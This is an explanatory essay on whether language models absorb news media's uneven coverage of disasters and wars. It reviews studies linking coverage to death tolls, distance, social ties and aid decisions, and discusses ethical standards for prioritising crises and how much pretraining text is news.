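# Do language models inherit skewed judgments of which harms and crises matter?

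## What it would mean to misjudge which crises matter

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text from a very large collection of human writing. Some of that writing is news, and news outlets report some wars and disasters far more than others that do as much harm. People ask chatbots what is happening in the world, where to give money and which cases to handle first. If the models picked up the imbalance in news coverage, their answers could steer attention and aid to the wrong places.

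*Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report* (Dragomir, 2025) compares the number of news articles on ten emergencies with United Nations figures on need. About 12.7 million people needed aid in Ukraine and about 10 million in Ethiopia. Ukraine got 19.4 articles a day, roughly twenty times as many as Ethiopia, and about sixteen times as many per person in need. The outlets all publish in English and most are Western, so a count of Ethiopian newspapers would surely look different. Similar numbers of people in need also do not prove equal suffering. Even so, the figures on need give no reason to expect a gap that large.

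What a model should say about this pair depends on who is asking and why. A student may want to know how many Ethiopians need aid. A donor may want to know where $1,000 would do the most good. An aid agency may want field reports sorted overnight without human supervision. A model could do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, partly because its abilities come from different stages of its development.

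### Where a model's answers come from

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run the model over trillions of words, and it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. A training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers so that its predictions improve slightly. The model tends to learn facts that appear often and in many wordings, but it often misses those that appear only a handful of times. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state after training without being given any documents.

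In post-training, the next stage, developers supply examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or other models score highly. This teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, refuse some requests, and take care to treat groups of people fairly. Post-training usually adds few facts about a country such as Ethiopia, but it can substantially change which of two people a model prioritizes. A model's factual knowledge and its apparent values therefore come partly from different stages of training, and there is no reason to assume that they are skewed in the same direction.

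Many chatbots also search the web to answer questions and add the pages they find to the model's input. Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026) reported that OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, released $160 million for 12 badly underfunded crises on 2 October 2026. A model whose pretraining ended that summer was not trained on any news of the decision, but with search it can give the sum and the date. Search fills such gaps well. However, it can only find what has been published, so it finds less about a crisis that gets one article a day.

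### Knowing, rating, choosing and acting

"The model is biased against poor countries" can mean at least four things, and a separate kind of test goes with each.

| | What the tester does | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Asks how many people in Ethiopia need aid | An answer of 3 million, against a UN figure of 10 million |
| Rating | Supplies the facts of a crisis and asks how severe or urgent it is | A lower score for the same facts when the country's name changes |
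| Choosing | Offers one aid convoy and two towns, and demands a pick | A steady tilt towards one country that no defensible standard supports |
| Acting | Puts the model to work on a stream of reports | Reports from one country reach staff late, or never |

A model can underrate a crisis because it has the wrong facts or because it gives the crisis too little weight, and it can be hard to tell which from the rating alone. A model that wrongly believes 3 million people in Ethiopia need aid will reasonably score that crisis below Ukraine's. Giving the model the correct number and asking again shows the cause. If the gap closes, the model lacked the facts, and better documents will fix the problem. A gap that remains means the weighting itself is off. Researchers isolate the weighting with matched pairs, which are two cases that differ in only one attribute, such as the country named.

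Choices are harder to interpret because the model must pick one option even when it rates both almost equally. A model that would score two towns 7.1 and 7.0 might send the convoy to the same town every time, making a tiny difference look like a strong preference.

A skew can affect what a model does in a working system without showing up in any opinion it states. Dragomir's study shows how this could happen. A keyword rule settled the obvious articles, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the titles and snippets of the rest and labelled each one relevant or irrelevant. Human checkers agreed with its labels 93% of the time, and recall was 90%, so about one relevant article in ten was missed. Misses spread evenly across the ten crises would have done little damage, but if they fell mostly on Ethiopia, the study undercounted coverage of that crisis. Dragomir drew the check sample from every crisis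 but gives only an overall agreement rate, so readers can't tell how the misses were distributed. Dragomir does caution that GPT models reflect patterns in their training data.

The four can diverge widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model, asked to answer from memory, gives 3 million for Ethiopia, and so fails at knowing. With the UN figures in its input, it rates Ethiopia and Ukraine about equally, so it passes at rating. When forced to choose between one life in each country, it picks the Ethiopian nine times in ten, and some large models do lean this way in forced-choice experiments. An aid agency then uses it to rank topics each morning, and it orders them by the number of reports received. Ukraine comes first every day because it has twenty reports for every one from Ethiopia. A researcher who ran only the memory test would report a skew against the poorer country, while one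 who ran only the forced choice would report a skew in its favour, even though both had measured correctly.

### Severity, urgency, newsworthiness and relevance

A question such as "which crisis is more important?" hides several others.

Severity is how much harm an event does, measured by deaths, people affected or unmet need. These measures can rank the same disasters differently. MIT Media Lab's *US media spoke more about Harvey than floods elsewhere* ranked four disasters of 2017 by the combined number of people killed and displaced. It placed Houston, where Hurricane Harvey killed 70 people and displaced 30,000, above Sierra Leone, where mudslides killed about 1,000 and displaced 2,000. Counting deaths alone would put Sierra Leone far above Houston. The gap between two crises also depends on whether need is counted as a total or as a share of the population. *The world's most neglected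 displacement crises*, a report by Abu-Hanna, Wanless and colleagues (2026) for the Norwegian Refugee Council, says that 30.4 million of Sudan's 46.8 million people need assistance, or 65%, compared with 21.2 million of 117.8 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or 18%. Headcounts also leave out intensity. CARE's *The 10 most under-reported humanitarian crises of 2025* (2026) reports more than 2.4 million people in need in the Central African Republic, and Dragomir's list gives 3.3 million for Gaza, but neither number measures how fast people are dying.

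A tester who marks a model's severity rating as wrong has already chosen a standard to judge it by. One sensible approach is to choose a standard that doesn't depend on press coverage. Abu-Hanna and colleagues include a country in their analysis only if it has more than 200,000 displaced people and is at level 4 or 5 on the INFORM severity index, a standard rating of humanitarian crises. They then score the countries that qualify on media reach, funding, political will and the scale of displacement.

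Urgency is how much is lost by waiting to respond. People trapped under rubble must be rescued within hours or days. A long displacement may harm far more people in total while a week's delay changes little, so it can be more severe but less urgent. Donor governments build a similar split into their budgets. For *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021) interviewed 30 senior officials in 16 large donor countries. They describe a fund for sudden or fast-worsening crises, which officials can spend at any time of year, and annual allocations, which usually make up 70 to 90 percent of the humanitarian budget. A model that marks every severe crisis "urgent" confuses severity with urgency, which is a serious mistake in triage (sorting cases by priority when not all can get help at once).

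Newsworthiness is how likely editors are to run a story. Dragomir lists the usual factors as closeness to Western powers, the involvement of elite nations, conflict, and strong pictures. Severity also matters, but much less in some places. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an estimate that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times the deaths of one in Eastern Europe to get equal US coverage. A place can also get more coverage because more happens there. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) account for this in German press coverage of landslides by predicting each country's coverage from its landslide record and examining how actual coverage differs from the prediction. That difference is close to what coverage skew means, although their external measures count landslides and not the harm they do.

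An event's relevance, or how much it bears on the person asking, also matters. Someone in Houston in August 2017 needed to hear about Hurricane Harvey first, however severe the floods in Bangladesh were. Relevance justifies a good deal of local coverage, but it doesn't justify all the extra attention Harvey received. The MIT Media Lab analysis found that media outside the United States also covered Harvey more than the floods elsewhere, even though they had no local readers to warn.

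A general-purpose chatbot has no home audience until the user supplies one. Suppose someone asks in English, with no other clue, "what are the most serious crises right now?" An answer organized around American concerns rests on an unstated assumption that the user is American. The same answer might be a good one if the user had written "I live in Ohio and want to know what affects me".

### When is a priority wrong?

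Judging whether a model knows the facts about a crisis requires no moral theory. Judging its severity ratings requires only an agreed scale, and identical facts should get the same score in any country. Its choices and actions are harder to judge because someone has to go without. *Alarming lack of funding for lifesaving aid in 2026* (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2026) reports that 21.9 million people in Afghanistan need aid in 2026 and that the official plan targets 17.5 million of them. A critic needs a standard to call a model's ordering of such claims to aid mistaken. At least four standards are in serious use, and they give different answers.

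The simplest standard is equal weight for equal harm. Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. His premises are that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Neither premise mentions distance, so a neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger in Bengal have the same claim to our help. We can test an adviser against this standard by changing only the country's name and checking that the advice stays the same.

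Singer conceded that we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs, which would be a reason to help that person first, but he thought that fast communication and expert observers in the field had mostly removed this reason. Three decades later, Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, still allowed that distance can affect how sure we are that help will arrive and work. For a language model, the "near" places are those its training text describes at length, so having more detailed information about Ukraine than about Ethiopia could be mistaken for a reason to send the money to Ukraine. Singer's answer still applies, because the UN publishes assessments of both countries and a model with search can use them.

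In the 1972 essay, Singer also infers a government's values from its spending. Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees, against a projected £440 million for its share of the Concorde airliner, and Singer inferred how it ranked the two. Researchers reason similarly when they infer an exchange rate between lives in two countries from a model's choices. Both inferences can go wrong because a government or a model may hold back when help seems unlikely to arrive, and the choice alone does not distinguish this from placing a low value on the lives at stake.

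Other philosophers give extra weight to the worse off. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap, and can move to a city that has treatment for the second child or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Parfit puts illustrative numbers on their well-being: 20 and 10 in the city, 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger sum, 34 against 30. Nagel nonetheless calls it more "urgent" to benefit the second child, even though that child gains only one unit and the healthy one gives up five. (Nagel's "urgent" is about the strength of a claim and has nothing to do with time running out. A model asked how urgent a crisis is could answer in either sense.)

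According to the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit distinguishes this from the belief that equality is good in itself, which implies that a disaster would be good in one way if it reduced the better off to everyone else's level. The priority view doesn't specify how much more a benefit to the worse off matters, and that choice can change the verdict. If we score each child's well-being by its logarithm, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before, the suburb is still the better choice. With a steeper discount, minus one divided by well-being, the city is slightly better, at −0.150 against −0.151. McCarthy defends the view's core idea but argues that the view as a whole fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

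On the priority view, people who are worse off should come first, so an adviser built on it should sometimes favour the claimant from the poorer country. Scoring every such choice as bias presupposes that the view is false. But nationality is only a rough proxy for being worse off. If a prompt gives two patients the same income and health and changes only their passports, the priority view provides no reason to favour either one.

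Aid economists and utilitarians would rather ask where a unit of aid does the most good, which may not be in the most severe crisis. In Dragomir's list, Ukraine's aid plan works out at about $260 per person in need and Ethiopia's at $200, so money may go further in Ethiopia, though cost per person is a crude measure of good done. Access matters as well. OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, insisted that money alone would not reach people in the 12 crises without open roads and political will, so an extra dollar may achieve little this month in the worst-hit place. In practice, this standard often agrees with the priority view because, as Parfit notes, the same resources usually bring larger benefits to people who have less. A tester who wants to tell the two apart has to fix the size of the benefit in the prompt.

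Low news coverage can itself be a reason to give a crisis more aid. Humanitarian law and ethics, as Scott and colleagues summarise them, call for aid according to unmet need, meaning need that others are not already meeting. Many of the officials they interviewed believed that other governments follow the headlines, so some gave extra to "forgotten crises". A model's advice to pick Ethiopia over an equally severe but heavily reported emergency could rest on the same reasoning. The advice would be wrong only if the crisis in Ethiopia turned out to have plenty of funding.

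The last standard permits partiality towards one's own. The political philosopher David Miller argued in *On Nationality* (1995) that nations are communities whose members owe one another more than they owe outsiders. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) describes a family of views that go further, on which justice covers everyone in a community but no one outside it. He remarks that this restriction matters immensely because the greatest inequalities are global.

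Even on the view that people may favour their compatriots, a chatbot has none to favour. If a health ministry asks for a plan that puts its citizens first, the partiality is the ministry's, and on this view the model may help. Without such an instruction, the model has no one to be partial towards, and ranking crises by the interests of English-language newspapers fulfils no one's special duties. Partiality also doesn't justify giving a wrong number. A Kenyan donor who means to give only within Kenya, and who asks in passing how bad things are in Sudan, should still get the right answer.

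## Studies of news coverage: which disasters and wars get reported

Researchers have measured skew in foreign news since the 1960s, usually by checking which events on a list appear in a news archive. Most of this work is about natural disasters, which are numerous and have recorded death tolls. The researchers agree that equal harm gets unequal coverage, but disagree about how big the gap is and whether distance, wealth or something else explains it.

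### What makes an event news

Galtung and Ruge, two peace researchers in Oslo, set out the theory behind much of this work in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They compared the news media to a listener turning a radio dial in a world where many stations broadcast at once. They derived eight factors that make an event more likely to become news from simple ideas about perception. One is how long the event takes to unfold. A murder begins and ends between two issues of a daily paper, so it fits the publication schedule, while slow change goes unrecorded until it reaches a dramatic climax. An event must also be big enough to be recorded at all. Other factors favour events that are unambiguous, culturally familiar or surprising, and stories that are already running. Galtung and Ruge expected these eight factors to hold in any culture. They added four that they thought held at least in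 the north-western part of the world. These favour news about elite nations, elite people, named individuals and bad outcomes.

An event that is weak on one factor must be strong on others to be reported, which Galtung and Ruge called the complementarity hypothesis. A flood in a distant and unfamiliar country can still make the front page, but it has to kill more people than a nearby one. Later researchers tried to estimate how many more by calculating death ratios.

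Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had no observations of journalists at work. *International News*, a critique in the Journal of Peace Research, argued that most attempts to test the theory were unsatisfactory, partly because they neglected data from outside the media. This is a serious gap because a newspaper archive can show that most disaster stories are about earthquakes, but not that earthquakes get too much space, which depends on how many floods the papers left out.

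In 1986, William Adams compared the death tolls of 35 major natural disasters with their airtime on US television. According to Heeger's *Natural Disasters and CNN* (2007), he found almost no relationship between the two. Airtime did correlate with distance from New York, and a country's popularity with American tourists accounted for about a third of the variation. Adams also expressed the regional differences as ratios, and according to CathNews New Zealand's *The Western bias inherent in disaster reporting* (2017), one Italian death equalled three Romanian, nine Latin American, 11 Middle Eastern or 12 Asian deaths.

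Thirty-five events are too few to establish that deaths don't affect coverage, since one or two very deadly disasters that the networks ignored could hide a relationship. Fifteen years later, Douglas Van Belle repeated the analysis on a larger set of disasters from 1964 to 1996 and found that coverage in the New York Times rose with the number of deaths, closeness to Washington and the number of American tourists. Income per head, language and press freedom had no significant influence.

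Tourism probably stands in for a more general sense of connection. Heeger compares two disasters less than a year apart. In the first week after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, CNN gave it about 43.5 minutes of its main evening news each night. The Pakistan earthquake of October 2005 got 6.5 minutes. The tsunami killed two or three times as many people and received nearly seven times the airtime. Thailand had almost 12 million foreign visitors in 2004, and Pakistan had about 650,000. (The tsunami also struck at least a dozen countries, so tourism can't take all the credit.)

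### American television, 1968 to 2002

The economists Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries for *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, using EM-DAT, a database maintained by the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED). They counted a disaster as covered if an evening news programme on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN ran a story between two days before the event and 40 days after it, with both the country and the type of disaster in the headline or abstract. Only about one disaster in ten met these criteria.

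They then estimated how the chance of coverage varied by type of disaster, holding constant the country, the year, the month and the numbers killed and affected. From this they calculated how many people each type would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person.

| Disaster type | Share covered by the networks | Deaths needed to match one in an eruption |
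|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The famous estimate that a food shortage needs 38,920 times as many deaths as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage is calculated from a regression. In that regression, an eruption is 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than a food shortage with the same death toll. Among disasters with complete records, a tenfold rise in deaths adds about 14 points. Closing the gap therefore takes about 4.6 tenfold rises, or roughly 40,000 times as many deaths. Because the gap is in the exponent, small errors in it change the ratio greatly. The standard error on the food-shortage estimate is 10 points, and a shift of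 that size multiplies or divides the ratio by about five. The sample also held only 38 food shortages, of which about one (3%) made the news. It's safe to conclude that slow disasters need many more deaths than sudden ones to get on television, but the 38,920 figure is too imprecise to treat as a measurement.

Eisensee and Strömberg compared continents while holding the type of disaster constant. In news coverage, one death in Europe was equivalent to 3 in South and Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific. The 40-to-1 ratio between Africa and Eastern Europe mentioned earlier comes from the paper's introduction, but the ratio in the underlying table is 45 to 1 and compares Africa with Europe as a whole. Similarly, the introduction gives the 40,000 figure for drought, while the table gives it for food shortages. These ratios are also imprecise, since a change of one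 standard error roughly doubles or halves them.

Before any adjustment, the networks covered 13% of Asian disasters and 4% of African ones. After adjustment, the difference between the two continents disappears. Part of the original difference arose because Africa has more droughts and food shortages, slow disasters that get little television coverage wherever they happen. Both continents still get less coverage than Europe.

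Coverage also depended more on deaths than on the number of people affected. Across the full sample, ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, while ten times as many people affected raised it by only about three. A drought that ruins the harvest for five million people but causes few recorded deaths is therefore at a disadvantage. In American relief decisions, the two numbers had about equal weight.

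### How the Olympics affected disaster relief

Eisensee and Strömberg begin with two storms in India to illustrate how network news coverage may affect American disaster relief. The first killed 250 people and affected 40,000 at a quiet time for news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American relief. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people and also affected 40,000. That day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting instead. The ambassador made no declaration, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government.

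Comparing two storms wouldn't show whether news coverage affects relief, because the storms could differ in many other ways. A simple correlation between coverage and relief wouldn't show it either, because terrible disasters attract both. The economists therefore used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which change the amount of coverage a disaster gets but have nothing to do with how bad it is. News pressure is the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three segments. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, it was 16 and a half minutes, which left little time for disaster coverage.

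A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the part of the US aid agency that responds first. When the top three news segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and one in the busiest news period needed nearly six times as many as one in the quietest.

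These effects fall mainly on borderline cases. However much other news there is, the United States will send relief after a catastrophe on the scale of the 2004 tsunami and won't after a minor landslide. Coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, though with a standard error of 25. The economists thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points.

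The Olympics may reduce relief by distracting officials as well as by displacing news coverage of disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the politically charged summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also looked only at periods of medium or low news pressure, because a slow news period would probably make an ambassador keener to declare a disaster only by putting more disasters on television. The estimated effect of coverage on relief barely changed, but it became much less precise with fewer cases.

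I find this the most persuasive evidence that coverage skew changes who gets help, with one reservation about applying it today.

Network news programs in those years ran for a fixed half hour, so one story pushed out another. News websites have no such limit, so this crowding is probably weaker there. The data also don't show why officials respond to coverage. They may feel public pressure, want good publicity or believe that airtime reflects what voters care about. Interviews with aid officials provide better evidence of their reasons.

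### 466 outlets in 123 countries

Fetzer and Garg (2025) looked beyond American television in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*. Their data covers 466 outlets from 123 countries, publishing in 44 languages, with at most five outlets per country. They matched about 135 million articles from 2016 onwards with 3,769 disasters in the EM-DAT disaster database. The work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 under a new title.

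Unlike the earlier studies, they measured how much each outlet's coverage of a foreign country rose above its usual level during the three days after a disaster began there. They also removed the effect of anything that shifted the news everywhere on a given day. These choices affect all their findings. They excluded coverage of disasters in the outlet's own country.

Fetzer and Garg found that an earthquake raised foreign coverage of the country it struck by 7.4% on average. Technological accidents, such as transport crashes, raised it by 2.9%, wildfires by 2.1% and storms by 1.3%. They detected no robust rise for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The order was broadly similar across reporting countries, so it isn't specific to Western newsrooms.

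These averages don't adjust for how deadly the events were, so severity explains some of the difference in coverage. In Eisensee and Strömberg's older sample, the average earthquake killed 1,522 people and the average flood killed 170. That study did adjust for deaths, and still found that floods got far less coverage than earthquakes. Counting articles over three days also misses coverage that builds over months, as it does for droughts, which have no clear first day. Fetzer and Garg tried a window of a week on either side, which helps with floods but hardly with droughts.

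Coverage rose substantially once a disaster killed more than about 20 people, which is broadly consistent with Galtung and Ruge's threshold. Outlets around the world gave deadlier disasters more coverage, and the increase was proportionally steepest in countries whose media generally react least to foreign disasters.

To see what else mattered, Fetzer and Garg trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions between variables. Ties between the two countries, including distance, language, trade and colonial history, explained about 0.5% of the variation in the rise in coverage. The type of disaster, its death toll and its duration explained about 12%. Together, the two sets of variables explained about 19%, more than their sum, so ties seem to work mostly by changing how strongly editors react to deaths. About four-fifths of the variation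 remains unexplained.

Social and genetic ties between countries strengthened the reaction to deaths most. Fetzer and Garg measured social ties by the number of Facebook friendships between two countries, relative to the number of users in each. Genetic similarity may only reflect old migrations, and they couldn't separate its effect from that of better information flow between connected peoples. Trade, language, religion and colonial history had much weaker effects.

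They used the model to predict how outlets would respond to hypothetical storms. For German media, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh produces about the same relative rise in coverage as one that kills 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. For Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh match 100 in either Italy or Mexico. These ratios are much smaller than 45 to one, and their direction depends on which country's media is reporting.

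The published version seems to keep the preprint's main results, but it is unclear how many disasters it covers. The University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) gives the same figures as the preprint, with 3,769 disasters, a 7.4% rise for earthquakes and a threshold near 20 deaths. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) gives "over 2,600" disasters. Both universities took part in the study, and neither announcement explains the difference. Bonn's announcement repeats the comparison between 62 deaths in Mexico and 100 in Bangladesh. The 43 deaths in Italy and the percentages of variation explained come from the preprint.

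### Does coverage follow proximity and wealth instead of severity?

Disasters that kill more people are more likely to be covered, but a death in one place or one kind of disaster counts for much more than a death in another. Eisensee and Strömberg's regressions clearly show that deaths raise the chance of coverage, and Fetzer and Garg found the same for outlets around the world. People often go too far in summarising this research, saying that coverage depends on proximity and money and not on severity. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017), for instance, concluded from Eisensee and Strömberg's results that media attention doesn't reflect the number of people a disaster kills or affects.

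The evidence on distance is less settled. In *The distance bias in natural disaster reporting*, Berlemann and Thomas (2019) studied three US news shows and found that the chance of coverage depended on how far away the disaster was, and rose with the country's level of development and its importance as an export market. Bonn's announcement, by contrast, quotes Fetzer as saying that the role of social ties has nothing to do with geographical proximity. Warwick's announcement of the same paper says that headlines often reflect "drama and proximity", apparently using "proximity" in a looser, social sense.

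The studies' designs explain much of the disagreement. When all the outlets are from one country, the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between near and far places. Mexico is close to the United States, but it also sends migrants there, receives American tourists and trades heavily with it, so it is hard to tell from American news shows alone which of these an editor responds to. With 123 reporting countries, the same storm is near some newsrooms and far from others, and some distant newsrooms have strong personal ties to the place, so researchers have a much better chance of separating the effects of distance and ties.

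The studies also measure different things. Berlemann and Thomas asked whether a disaster was covered at all, while Fetzer and Garg measured the rise over an outlet's usual coverage. Suppose a German outlet normally runs 40 articles a day about Italy and two about Bangladesh, and a storm in each country raises its coverage by 10%. By Fetzer and Garg's measure, the outlet has treated the storms equally, yet it has published four extra articles a day about Italy and one extra article every five days about Bangladesh. Their method removes the usual difference in coverage between countries to isolate the effect of the disaster. Developers of language models should care about the total amount of text on each country, so they need to add that difference back.

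Wealth appears as a predictor mainly in studies of total coverage. In *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, Kong and Purves found that a country's wealth and its trade with the UK predicted coverage in British newspapers better than the number of disasters there did. But the number of disasters is a weak measure of severity, because it counts a flood that displaces 200 people the same as one that displaces two million, so the finding leaves open how well coverage tracks the harm disasters do. They also found that detailed place names appeared almost exclusively in stories about Europe, so a British report of a flood elsewhere might name only the province or capital.

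Counts of stories can show the opposite pattern from Fetzer and Garg's ratios. The Wire Science reported that in August 2017 more than 650 English-language news sources in India ran 3,282 stories about Hurricane Harvey and 344 about the floods in neighbouring Bangladesh. It put the death toll from that season's floods at over 1,200 across India, Bangladesh and Nepal, compared with 70 in Houston. The preference for elite nations that Galtung and Ruge described would predict this difference in coverage, as would the ease of reprinting American copy in English, but distance and personal ties would not.

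Reporters' access to a disaster can affect coverage more than the death toll or the country's wealth or political importance. A cyclone struck India in October 1999, and floods hit Mozambique four months later. The floods received at least four times the media attention and almost eight times the humanitarian aid, although the cyclone killed at least ten times as many people, according to research by Olsen, Carstensen and Høyen that Heeger describes. Aid agencies and the South African Air Force had helped reporters reach the floods quickly, and the pictures were dramatic. Indian authorities kept journalists out of the disaster zone for five days, and by then foreign editors had lost interest.

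### Wars and long emergencies

The large statistical studies leave out wars. Eisensee and Strömberg excluded man-made emergencies because politics affects both the violence and the response to it. Wars are also too few and too different from one another for the comparisons that work with thousands of floods and storms.

In Dragomir's analysis of 78,667 articles on ten crises, Gaza averaged 58.5 articles a day, with about 3.3 million people in need. The Democratic Republic of the Congo averaged 1.5, with 21.2 million in need. Per person in need, Gaza received about 250 times as many articles. Chad averaged 0.06 articles a day, or roughly one every 17 days across all the outlets.

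Coverage came in bursts. Articles about Afghanistan surged in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul, and dropped after September while food shortages worsened. Coverage of Ukraine has declined gradually since the war in Gaza began. The average for Gaza starts on 7 October 2023 and so covers only wartime, while an average for an older crisis may include quiet years. Some of the gap could therefore come from the choice of dates.

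The number of articles also overstates how many editors decided for themselves what to cover. Canadian, Australian and Irish outlets tended to follow the larger American and British ones, and often relied on the same news agencies. If an agency sends no reporter to Chad, dozens of newspapers have no agency story from there to reprint.

Coverage of the two most heavily reported wars, Ukraine and Gaza, differed in tone as well as amount. Dragomir classed 27.7% of the sentiment in Ukraine coverage as positive, mostly in stories of resistance and solidarity, compared with 2.5% for Gaza.

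Ten crises can't show which feature of a war attracts reporters. Gaza and Ukraine both involve Western allies, major powers, intense fighting and abundant footage, so Dragomir can't separate the effects of these features. The report's size makes the gap in coverage hard to dismiss, but its explanation is only a reasonable reading of the cases. Researchers have also counted articles per conflict event in 22 countries, which adds more cases but introduces a new measurement problem.

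### How well do we know which events were severe?

Figures for severity ought to be independent of press coverage, and the standard sources are only partly so.

EM-DAT includes a disaster if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or prompts a state of emergency or a call for international help. This excludes smaller events, and larger ones can also be missing if nobody recorded them. CRED's definition, as Heeger quotes it, also requires the event either to overwhelm local capacity and lead to a request for outside help, or to be recognized by a multilateral agency or at least two other sources, which can include the media. A flood that no agency assessed and no reporter visited may therefore be missing from the list researchers use to look for neglected floods.

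Of the 5,212 disasters in Eisensee and Strömberg's sample, 3,714 had a figure for deaths and only 2,926 had figures for both deaths and people affected. After corresponding with CRED, they treated zeros as missing values. They also noted that relief work often involves collecting data, and that USAID is one of the main suppliers of it. A disaster that received American help is therefore more likely to have a recorded death toll. Fetzer and Garg acknowledge similar gaps for smaller disasters and under-represented regions.

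Even a recorded death toll may be far off. *A General Note about Earthquake Casualty Totals* explains that some bodies are never found, and different agencies may count the same victim more than once. Drought deaths are harder to count, because hunger weakens people who then die of measles or diarrhoea, and someone has to decide whether to attribute those deaths to the drought.

These errors push the results in different directions. If places with few reporters also record too few of their dead, their disasters were worse than the official numbers show, and the true neglect is greater than the studies suggest. The link between deaths and coverage would also look stronger than it is, because press attention would lead to more deaths being recorded. Random errors make the link look weaker, which inflates the death ratios because they depend on it exponentially. If a tenfold rise in deaths really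 adds 18 percentage points to the chance of coverage, not 14, and the gaps between types are unchanged, the ratio for food shortages drops from about 39,000 to about 3,600. Correcting the link in the same proportion would lower Africa's ratio from 45 to about 19. Coverage would still be skewed, but less than the published ratios suggest.

Counts of conflict events have the same weakness, but it is more severe. The best-known databases, ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, rely heavily on news reports, alongside local organisations and other sources. For example, two provinces might each have 100 clashes. Journalists learn of 80 in the first and write 800 articles about them, but learn of only 10 in the second and write 50. A database built from those reports would show 10 articles per clash in the first province and 5 in the second, a twofold difference. The true figures are 8 and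 0.5, a sixteenfold difference. Someone checking a language model against this database would mark it correct if it described the second province as nearly peaceful.

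## How a skew in the news could pass into a model

News outlets cover some disasters and wars far more than others of equal severity. News makes up a sizeable part of pretraining text, and models recall what appears frequently in that text better than what appears rarely. If a model also treats the crises it recalls best as the most important, and post-training doesn't change this, its judgments will be skewed in the same way as the coverage.

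The coverage studies support the claim about the press, and the evidence on the make-up of training text and on recall is also fairly good. There is much less evidence that recall affects judgments of importance, and the whole argument depends on that effect.

### How much of the training text is news

The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish their training text, so researchers study open collections instead. Most of these come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an early collection that Google built from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. Google's patent site contributed the most text, but Wikipedia, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were also among the top 25 sites. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a random sample of pages. India hosted 3.4%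 as many pages as the US and Nigeria 0.03% as many, even though each has tens of millions of English speakers. Some Nigerian publishers surely rent servers abroad, so the count understates how much Nigerians wrote.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned Common Crawl text by format. News articles made up 9.0% and encyclopedia-like articles 3.6%. Developers often run a quality filter over such text and keep only the highest-scoring pages. One popular filter, which favours educational pages, cut news to 6.7% and raised encyclopedia-like text to 15.2%. Another cut news to 3.9% and raised encyclopedia-like text to 6.9%. The collection held two and a half times as much news as encyclopedia-like text before filtering, but only about half as much after either filter.

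The share of news among pages that discuss a given crisis, such as a famine, matters more than the overall share of 4 to 9%, because most web pages are about products, hobbies or people's lives. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show how far the two kinds of share can differ. They searched a collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 1.64% of all documents matched, but the share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Just 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so the wording had spread widely. News copy may be just as common among pages about an obscure cyclone.

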